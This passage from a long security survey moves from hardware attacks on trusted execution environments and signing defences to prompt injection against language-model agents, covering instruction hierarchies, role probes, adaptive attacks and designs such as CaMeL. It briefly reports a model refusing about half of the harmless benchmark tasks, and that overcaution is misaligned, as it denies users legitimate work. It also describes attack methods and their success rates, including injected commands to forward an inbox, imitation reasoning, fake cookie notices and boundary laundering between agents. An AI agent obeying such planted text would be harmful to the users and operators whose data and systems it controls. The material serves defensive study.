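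*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker could use faulty checks to steal a chip's root secret with software alone. AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that signs attestation reports. Its signing key depends on the root secret, a seed in the chip, and on the firmware version, so old, flawed firmware shouldn't be able to sign as a newer version. The researchers exploited a flaw in firmware decryption on EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of these chips, to run their own code on the security processor. They then used a second flaw, in the circuit that controls access to the chip's permanent storage, to read the seed. An attacker with the seed can calculate the signing key for a fully updated version, and installing the update doesn't change the seed.

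### Cheap hardware on the memory bus

The other attacks on protected virtual machines used a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All of them encrypt data before it leaves the processor for memory. In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks, which showed how much someone with access to the wires could still learn or change:

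| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Protected data on Intel servers, and control over what AMD's protected memory contained |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation keys |

Battering RAM is a replay attack. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that redirects memory requests so that the processor reads old encrypted data instead of the current contents. The processor decrypts the old data because it has no way to check whether the data is current. Intel's first version of SGX used counters and MACs to make this check, but it initially covered only 128 megabytes of memory. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* attributes the later omission of these protections to a choice of scalability over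 freshness and integrity. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, and KU Leuven said the new attack showed that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks required only observing memory traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program writes either 0 or 1 to one address, an observer sees one of two encrypted values there and can learn which is which. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from encrypted to plain text. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this method to recover the key of the processor's signing software as it ran, first on older servers and then, in TEE.fail, on newer ones with DDR5 memory. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* notes that the attacker must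 also control the operating system's kernel.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report about software that isn't running. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and the report still received Intel's highest trust rating. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on its accelerators outside any protected environment.

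Both processor makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel had made a statement to the same effect in reply to WireTap and said that TEE.fail didn't change it.

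This accurately describes what the products claim, but many customers buy protected virtual machines so that they don't have to trust the company running the servers, and that company has physical access. Guarding one data centre doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to pose as a protected machine anywhere. A customer who accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor can't tell the impostor from a protected machine.

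Physical protection therefore has to come with evidence of where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular provider's data centre, so that they could refuse reports from servers elsewhere. This doesn't protect against the provider's own staff, or against a government that orders the provider to help. Memory encryption that guarantees freshness would stop Battering RAM, but stopping an observer who only reads the traffic would require encryption that never repeats a value. Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a microcode update, according to the forum post, so either change would have to wait for new processors.

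### More signers, public logs and independent builds

A vendor can limit the damage from one stolen key by requiring several signatures on each release. Threshold signing offers similar protection without changing the machines that check signatures. The vendor splits the private key into shares, and a minimum number of holders can jointly produce one ordinary signature. Suppose any three of five holders can sign, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing a share to an intruder each year. The chance that an intruder collects three shares in a year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. In practice the risks are rarely independent, because the five holders may use the same kind of computer or report to the same manager.

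Threshold signing would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. If five employees had each received the finished update from the build system, all five would have signed the backdoor. To detect it, they would have needed a way to compare the program with its source code.

A transparency log makes it harder to misuse a key in secret. The vendor publishes the hash of every release in a list to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove any. A machine then rejects a release that comes without proof of its place in the log. The log combines its entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. With four entries, the calculation is:

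```
root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )
```

To prove that c is in the log, the vendor supplies d and H(a || b). The machine calculates the root from these and compares it with the one the log's operator signed. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about 20 hashes for a million entries. Google keeps such a log for its Pixel phones' firmware.

A thief with the signing key would have to publish the malicious release in the log before any machine accepted it. The vendor could then notice an entry it didn't make, but the first victims may install the release before anyone looks. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to the victims and another to everyone else, so independent witnesses have to compare the roots they receive. The log would have listed SolarWinds' altered update as a normal release because the company itself published it.

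Reproducible builds address that gap. If developers remove every source of variation, such as the time of compilation, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An independent team with Orion's source code would have got a different hash from the one SolarWinds signed. The vendor could also require each holder of a key share to rebuild the program before signing. Reproducible builds work best for open-source software. For a closed product like Orion, or for most PC firmware, customers would depend on whichever outsiders the vendor let see the code.

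A rebuild also can't reveal malicious code that was already in the source. XZ Utils is a compression program found on most Linux systems. In 2024 someone who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust put a backdoor in its official release. Distributions that built the program from the release files reproduced the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logging in to his test machine took half a second longer than it should have.

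## 2022 to 2026: language models asked to rank instructions by source

Signatures, logs and independent builds help ensure that a machine runs the program its owner intended. This was enough for the pump, because its programmers had decided in advance what each command would do. The waterworks might instead give the controller's job to an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with software tools. The agent would read requests from staff, look things up in email and use its tools to operate the valves. Its behaviour would come from trained weights, and no programmer would have written a branch for an email that contains the words "open valve 3".

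### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Early models continued whatever text they got. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "What is 1+1?" and produces "What is 2+2?" To get an answer, people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Model makers later replaced these words with role labels, which software adds and users can't edit.

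A chat model's input usually contains four kinds of text: a system message with the developer's instructions, user messages with requests, tool outputs such as web pages or emails, and the model's own earlier output. The serving code, which runs the model and passes text to it, joins these into one sequence and marks where each part begins with special tokens. These tokens have different numbers from the tokens used for ordinary text. If a stranger types a marker's characters into an email, the serving code can convert them into ordinary tokens that only spell out the marker, which prevents the stranger from starting a new system message.

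The label can therefore be authentic on arrival without cryptography. The serving code can identify text from the email tool because it fetched the text itself, much as an operating system can identify which program on its own computer made a request. But the code has to apply the labels correctly, which *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats as a security requirement because training gives text under a privileged label more influence over the model. If the code copied an email into the system message, whoever wrote the email would gain that influence.

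The pump's code compares the sender's name with a list before it does anything else. A language model has no such step. It processes the label as a few more tokens in the sequence, and training alone determines how much the label affects the output.

### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

The software developer Simon Willison named the resulting problem "prompt injection" in a blog post on September 12, 2022. Someone without authority places text in a model's input, and the model treats the text as a command or lets the text redirect its actions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an email assistant whose user asks it to read out the latest message. The message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. The assistant is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

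Wallace and colleagues compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A chat model receives instructions and other text in one sequence, so Wallace and colleagues tried to train it to separate them. In their hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs.

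A model that follows the hierarchy should still obey lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher ones. A car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but it shouldn't obey a user who tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. To make training examples of compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in one message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

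Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the hierarchy improved its robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training. Explaining the hierarchy in a system message helped much less. The trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still get through.

They had also trained the model never to follow an instruction found in a web page or other tool output, and said that this needed refinement. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an email asking when a company will release its next model. An agent told to summarize new emails should only report the question, but an agent told to answer them should reply, within any limits the system message sets. A correct label gives the source of the text, but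 the model still has to work out whether the text counts as an instruction.

### IH-Challenge: training against an attacker

OpenAI later added a level for application developers, and now reserves the system level for its own rules. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting policy as a calculation. Each level's instructions permit a set of replies, C, and B is the set of replies still allowed after considering each level in turn:

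```
order:  system > developer > user > tool

B₀ = all possible replies
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if at least one reply is in both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

Suppose the developer's message forbids opening valve 3 and the user asks for a one-sentence answer. The agent can follow both instructions, so it should answer in one sentence and leave the valve shut. An email that says "open valve 3" conflicts with the developer's message, so the agent should ignore the email.

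Taken literally, a ranking of instructions by source lets through an email's command to "open valve 2" if no higher-ranked instruction mentions that valve. An access control list, by contrast, blocks anything it doesn't name. Researchers have therefore had to add rules to the ranking. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, and Kariyappa and Suh require actions to stay within what the higher levels authorized. Under either rule, the model has to judge which actions its user would have wanted.

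To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues prepared tasks in which a high-level message sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only valid JSON, a standard data format. A short Python program can check whether a reply obeys the rule. The researchers left the lower-level message blank, and during training a second model, with no safety limits of its own, filled it with an attack. This attacker tested a message on the current version of the model in training and used the result to revise it, up to a fixed number of tests. The model in training then answered the final message several times, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to make answers that passed the check more likely. As the model improved, the attacker had to find harder attacks.

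The Python checks matter because a model can learn to fool another model that grades it. A model can also learn to refuse whenever a message mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as one in which the password is explicitly not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on a set of safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

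They applied the full method to GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in its system message, it behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, down from 6.6%. Its score on a fixed set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. However, it did no better when system and developer instructions conflicted (86%), and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

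*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, with training that also accounts for how serious each violation is. It reports that no earlier published method had gone beyond three or four levels.

### Role probes

These scores measure only a model's outputs. A model might resist an injected command because it distinguishes tool output from user requests, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. The second kind of resistance is less useful against a new attack. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of several models to find out which explanation was correct.

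As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that detects only the role label. In ordinary conversations, text labelled as the user's also sounds like a user, so they trained the probe on passages of general web text instead. They put each passage, word for word, under five labels in turn: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. Only the label differed, so the probe had to learn how the label changes the hidden states.

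They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each token, the probe gave the probability that it belonged to the model's own reasoning. The averages for the text that really was reasoning were:

| Labels on the conversation | Probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

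With correct labels, the user's text averaged only 3%, so the probe could tell the two apart. In the last case, all the text was labeled "user", but the probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being the user's. The style of the text affected the hidden states in the same way as a label, and it outweighed the real label when the two conflicted.

One conversation with one model is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues ran a larger test. They took user messages from 200 real conversations, relabelled them as tool output and ran them through four open models. The average probability that this text came from the user was still between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and the probability for tool output never exceeded 20%. The waterworks' agent would be likely to make the same mistake with an email written like a staff request.

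The probe's readings, taken before the model produced any output, also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts in which an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same, varied the text around it, and grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classed the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

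This correlation might have another explanation, since text that makes a command look like the user's may also make it more persuasive. The link did hold when the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed. A second experiment, which used imitation reasoning in place of an ordinary command, gives better evidence of a cause. The imitation reasoning succeeded in 61% of attempts, and rewriting the same arguments in a different style reduced the rate to 10%.

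An agent that mistakes the source of a command doesn't always obey it. Most of the agents Ye and colleagues tested obeyed ordinary injected commands in at most 2% of attempts. When the web page also contained imitation reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist mainly by recognizing familiar attacks. Their results fit this conclusion, but they probed only four models, the largest with 120 billion weights, and a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. They suggest running role probes before and after installing a defence, to see whether it changes how the model represents sources or only teaches it to recognize more attacks.

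### Position, role and label

Ye and colleagues studied text that sounds as if it came from a different source. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied ordinary conflicts with no disguised text. In one of their tasks, five sources each contain a different instruction for capitalizing the same names, and no reply can follow more than one. Unlike an email, a system message comes first, has the system role, and may contain wording that identifies it as the operator's policy. Earlier benchmarks generally changed these three features together. Laddha and colleagues changed them separately while keeping the instructions the same, and scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models.

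Position had a large effect. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either one. When they were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63%. The model families also differed, as these ranges show:

| Model family | Later line wins, among user, tool and saved-note text | Operator's line wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
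| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy, and they are the only models here that usually followed the operator's instruction. Training is a plausible reason, but Laddha and colleagues caution that the model families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them.

The system role itself sometimes seemed to make a policy less effective. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, a policy at the start of the conversation prevailed less often as a real system message than as a user message with the words "operator policy" above it. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This may be partly because these chat formats put tool descriptions beside the system message, which changes the policy's surroundings as well as its role. The drop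 didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. Even so, a developer who assumes that the system message is the safest place for a rule could be wrong. Laddha and colleagues also cite work by Geng and colleagues in which phrases such as "CEO requires", which anyone can type into a user message, influenced models more than the system role did.

A model can also become less likely to follow a rule in the system message as the conversation grows. Kariyappa and Suh placed harmless exchanges between such a rule and a later request that conflicted with it. In one test, the system message required Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases with one exchange in between, and in none with eight. The rule was still in its input, and when the researchers asked it separately whether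 the request conflicted with the rule, it almost always answered correctly.

They also read the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. Some models overlooked the higher instruction, and some ranked the instructions wrongly. Others ranked them correctly and then broke the rule anyway. In one case the reasoning noted that the answer must not contain a secret access code, and the answer contained it. (Kariyappa and Suh treat such reasoning as evidence, not as a faithful record of everything the model computes.)

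These results are slightly at odds with those of Ye and colleagues, who attribute the failure to how models represent the source. The difference probably arises because Ye and colleagues tested text that imitates another source, while Kariyappa and Suh mostly tested open conflicts in which the source was clear. If both are right, a model that never mistook one source for another would still sometimes obey the wrong one. Its owner might not notice, because at most 3% of the replies to two-way conflicts in Laddha and colleagues' study mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

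### Hashes and secrets inside the prompt

Some designers have tried to strengthen the labels with cryptography. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security layer for agents and likens part of it to the MACs that protect requests between programs. The layer wraps each user message and tool output in tags that contain a short hash of the text and details such as its origin. It also adds rules to the prompt telling the model to treat text inside the tags as untrusted and not to follow instructions from tools by default.

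The hash and the rules work in different ways:

```
in code:        recompute the hash; if it differs from the tag, reject the text
in the prompt:  rule + tag + text  →  model  →  next token
```

When code recomputes the hash and compares it with the tag before the text reaches the model, an altered text fails every time, whatever it says. A model that is given the tag and a rule for using it doesn't recompute the hash. It treats the tag as more input for predicting a likely continuation, and a well-written email can make the wrong continuation likely despite the tag and the rule.

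Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lower number takes precedence, a rule that ordinary code can apply without error. Some models did well, especially when they reasoned before answering, but none followed the rule in as many as 95% of usable replies, even with only two priorities.

A correct hash can show that nobody has altered a text since the tool returned it, but not that anyone with authority wrote it. In an example from the A2AS paper, an email tool returns a message containing a stranger's injected command, and the hash covers that command along with the rest of the output. The model spots the command and leaves it out of its report, but this depends on the model's judgement. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the written rules differently, and that small models may not follow them reliably. A2AS also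 restricts an agent's tools in code outside the model, and those restrictions apply whether or not the model follows the rules.

A designer might instead tell the model to obey only text that contains a secret an attacker can't guess. Code can check a secret without revealing it, but a secret in a prompt can end up in the model's output, as the access code did. An attacker may also succeed without knowing the secret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that rely on something hidden from the attacker. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and accepts the text if the model returns the key. The researchers got past it every time with text that gave the model a different task but didn't stop it from repeating the key. The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden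 substitute for the user's request and looks for actions that happen in both runs. An automated attack succeeded in 76% of attempts without information about MELON, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

The attacks on Data Sentinel did not depend on guessing its key, which may have been impossible to guess. An attacker has to forge the tag to get past a MAC that code checks, but when the receiver is a model, the attacker can try to manipulate the model instead.

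### Trained defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, usually because the developers' tests used a fixed list of known attacks. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

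Trained defences did no better than the rest. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had allowed 2% of the attacks in a standard test for agents but allowed 96% of adaptive attacks. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case the researchers tried, often because the attacking text posed as a system message. More than 500 people also took part in a competition, and together they broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

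The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that a real attacker might not get. They argued that a designer has to plan for the strongest opponent, as Needham and Schroeder had when they assumed an intruder on every wire. The percentages therefore measure how well a defence holds up under determined attack, not how often an ordinary user would see an attack succeed.

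Nasr and colleagues didn't conclude that training is useless. They objected to training on fixed attacks, and noted that image classifiers had become meaningfully more robust when researchers searched for new attacks throughout the training. IH-Challenge does something similar, and Nasr is one of its authors. Guo and colleagues also tested the result with adaptive attackers. They hired 127 people, let them revise their attacks repeatedly and paid bounties for success, usually $510 to share for each combination of task and system:

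| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After IH-Challenge training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a second check of each answer | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is progress, since the testers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded about a third as often. But when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the trained model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The second check slowed the climb. Both adaptive tests used the kinds of task the model had trained on, with simple rules about words and PINs. The perfect score on prompt injections against agents came from a fixed set of attacks, the kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues had warned about.

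Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap with GPT-5.3. They had the model review each draft answer for violations and rewrite it if necessary. This cut violations by 86% under fixed attacks and by 45% under adaptive ones.

The argument for more training is that each round makes attacks harder, and that some of the resistance carries over to attacks the model hasn't seen. That may be enough for an assistant that drafts letters, but the waterworks needs more protection because one successful attack can open a valve. After IH-Challenge training, about 1 attempt in 250 succeeded, while a random guess at a 24-bit tag in a car succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. The comparison is rough, since skilled people wrote the attacks and guessing a tag takes no skill. It also leaves out that all copies of a model have the same weights, so text that works on one agent may work on many others, whereas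 a car maker can give every car its own key.

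## 2023 to 2026: code outside the model decides what may run

If the waterworks can't accept one successful attack in every 250 attempts, it can let ordinary code make the final decision instead of the model. The agent still reads requests and proposes commands, but the code checks each proposal against written rules before anything reaches a valve. If an email fools the model, the code rejects the resulting command, as long as the rules cover that case. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gave the main reason for relying on code: a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

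### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already proposed a design of this kind. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works like this:

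1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names VAR1 and VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it but can't send mail, and its output never reaches the privileged model, which can. Willison allowed one exception, for output that code can check completely, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

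Willison also called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The summary could still contain a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. The usual fallback is asking the user to approve each action, but Willison expected people to get tired of the requests and click "OK" without reading them.

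### "Send Bob the document he asked for"

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind identified another gap and described CaMeL, a system to close it. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for." Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes of their last meeting, which other people can edit. In Willison's design, the quarantined model would extract the address from the notes. Anyone who had listed their own address as Bob's would receive the document, even though the privileged model had chosen the right steps.

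In CaMeL, the privileged model acts as a planner. It sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and it writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program for Bob's document would be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
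document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient = address, attachment = document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model where the program says so. It also attaches tags to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two kinds, which record where a value came from and who may read it. In this example, the tags might be:

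| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file | People who were at the meeting |
| address | The notes file, through the quarantined model | People who were at the meeting |
| document | The user's drive, and the notes file, which supplied the name | People with whom the user has shared the document |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email could require that the recipient be trusted and have permission to read the attachment. The false address comes from a file that others can edit, and it isn't on the user's list of known addresses. The interpreter therefore stops the call or asks the user to approve it.

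The capabilities in CaMeL's name are tags that describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave a program the right to use an object. The tags don't guarantee a correct result. If someone changes the document's name in the notes to that of another document Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong file.

According to the DeepMind paper, which Willison quotes, CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in office software, banking, workplace chat and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Nikolaou and colleagues later measured how many of the ordinary tasks CaMeL completes when nobody attacks it. With its policies on and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97. The policies blocked at least 17 of the others. Another 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger planner might fix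 those failures.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 97 tasks without CaMeL. The completion rate ranged from 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 89% for GPT-5.5. They didn't test Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing these rates with the 49 tasks doesn't show how much CaMeL lowers the completion rate. They did measure that effect for agents working in groups.

### Fixed steps, changeable values

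An agent has control-flow integrity if it can follow only a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information, so untrusted text can't add a tool call. It has data-flow security if untrusted text also can't manipulate the values that the plan passes to its tools or uses to choose between steps. Willison's separation of the two models protects the control flow, while CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to protect the data flow.

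Suppose the planner at the waterworks writes "if tank 2 is nearly full according to the inspection report, open valve 2". Someone who tampers with the report can make the agent open valve 2 at the wrong time, but not valve 3, which isn't in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack branch steering. The agent still has control-flow integrity, since it only takes actions its plan allows.

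CaMeL's tags can also miss this kind of influence. Suppose a program sets "safe" to true and changes it to false only if an email contains a warning. If there is no warning, the interpreter never runs the line that changes the value, so "safe" keeps its trusted tag even though the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this criticism to Garby and colleagues and acknowledge that their own extension has the same flaw.

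### An agent that can't look before it plans

Branch steering matters more for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally look again before every action, but a planner that never sees the screen has to decide in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner put checks in its program, such as "is a cookie notice visible?", with a branch for each answer. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, a second quarantined call compares the description with the check, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

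These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for the AgentDojo programs. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't need.

To test branch steering, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Almost any plan for using the web includes a step that dismisses such notices, so an attacker can rely on that step. The vision model located the fake notice, the agent clicked on it, and the click led to a site the attacker had chosen. In another attack, the researchers changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned a position inside the advertisement when asked to locate something else.

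CaMeL's usual policies are hard to apply here. A rule can refer to an email's recipient, but a click at a given screen position might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, which exposed the fake notice in some kinds of advertisement but not others. They also asked a second model to check the first one's answer. It had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also rejecting legitimate actions, and it failed to catch the altered pixels.

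Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of the performance of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the system solved 28% of the same 109 tasks. They also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, from 24.4% of tasks to 29%, but the protected system had three attempts at each task. On first attempts alone, which is the comparable measure, it solved 22%, slightly below the unprotected score.

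The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with the second model's checks. Newer planners may do better, since the planners tested were models from 2025 and the choice of planner affected the results far more than the choice of vision model.

### One agent's data becomes another's instructions

A large system may divide its work among several agents, with an orchestrator that calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in such a system its own copy of CaMeL and asked the orchestrator to send someone named Julie a summary of some job applications. The applications were in a database where they had planted a command to email the data to an outside address.

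The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planner treats a request from the orchestrator as its user's instructions, so it trusted the planted command and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that some user request will lead to the same failure in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, assuming that each agent can pass on what its tools return.

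Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives the request and the data separate places in the call:

```
CaMeL on each agent:  notify("Send this to Julie: " + summary)
multi-CaMeL:          notify("Send the summary to Julie", {summary})
```

The receiving planner gets only the text in quotation marks. The interpreter rejects the call if that text depends on any tool's output. The summary keeps its tags when it passes to the next agent.

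To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents. They ran the 97 ordinary tasks without attacks, and 949 combinations of a task and an attack for each model:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
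| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents used boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, though with 949 attempts per model, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would still fit that result.

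The researchers ran these tests without any security policies, so only the fixed plans and the restrictions on communication caused the lost tasks. Policies could block more tasks, as they did in the test by Nikolaou and colleagues. Claude Fable 5's scores are also low because it refused about half of the harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

### Signing the prompt and the tool call

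CaMeL relies on its interpreter to track where each value came from, which is reasonable when one program runs the whole task. In a company, the agent, its tools and its data may be on different machines that run different software. Some designers have therefore returned to signatures, this time using code to check them.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, give every agent and every tool its own key. The agent's software signs each call together with the identifier of the policy that governs it:

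```
call = arguments, policy ID, tag
tag  = Sign(key, arguments || policy ID)
```

Code in front of the tool checks the tag, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and applies the rules. It combines the sender's policy with the tool's own and the company's, and allows only what all of them permit. If the agent may open valves 1 to 3, the pump station accepts commands for valves 2 to 4, and the company forbids valve 3, only valve 2 remains. Sequence numbers prevent replays. A tool can also require a signed statement that an earlier step, such as an approval, took place. Together, these checks take less than a millisecond for a tool on the same machine.

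The companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), extends the method to prompts. When an agent splits a user's request into smaller ones, its software signs each new prompt and includes the previous prompt's signature and the text of the original request. Each new prompt inherits every restriction on the previous one and can only add more. The agent's record of the conversation is a chain of hashes, similar to the measurements in a TPM, so a later change to any entry is detectable.

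Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, leave the agent less freedom. A member of staff writes and signs the list of steps before the agent starts. For the waterworks, it might look like this:

```
head:    signed by the supervisor; contains H(step 1)
step 1:  read the level in tank 2; contains H(step 2)
step 2:  open valve 2 by at most 30%; contains H(step 3)
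step 3:  close valve 2
```

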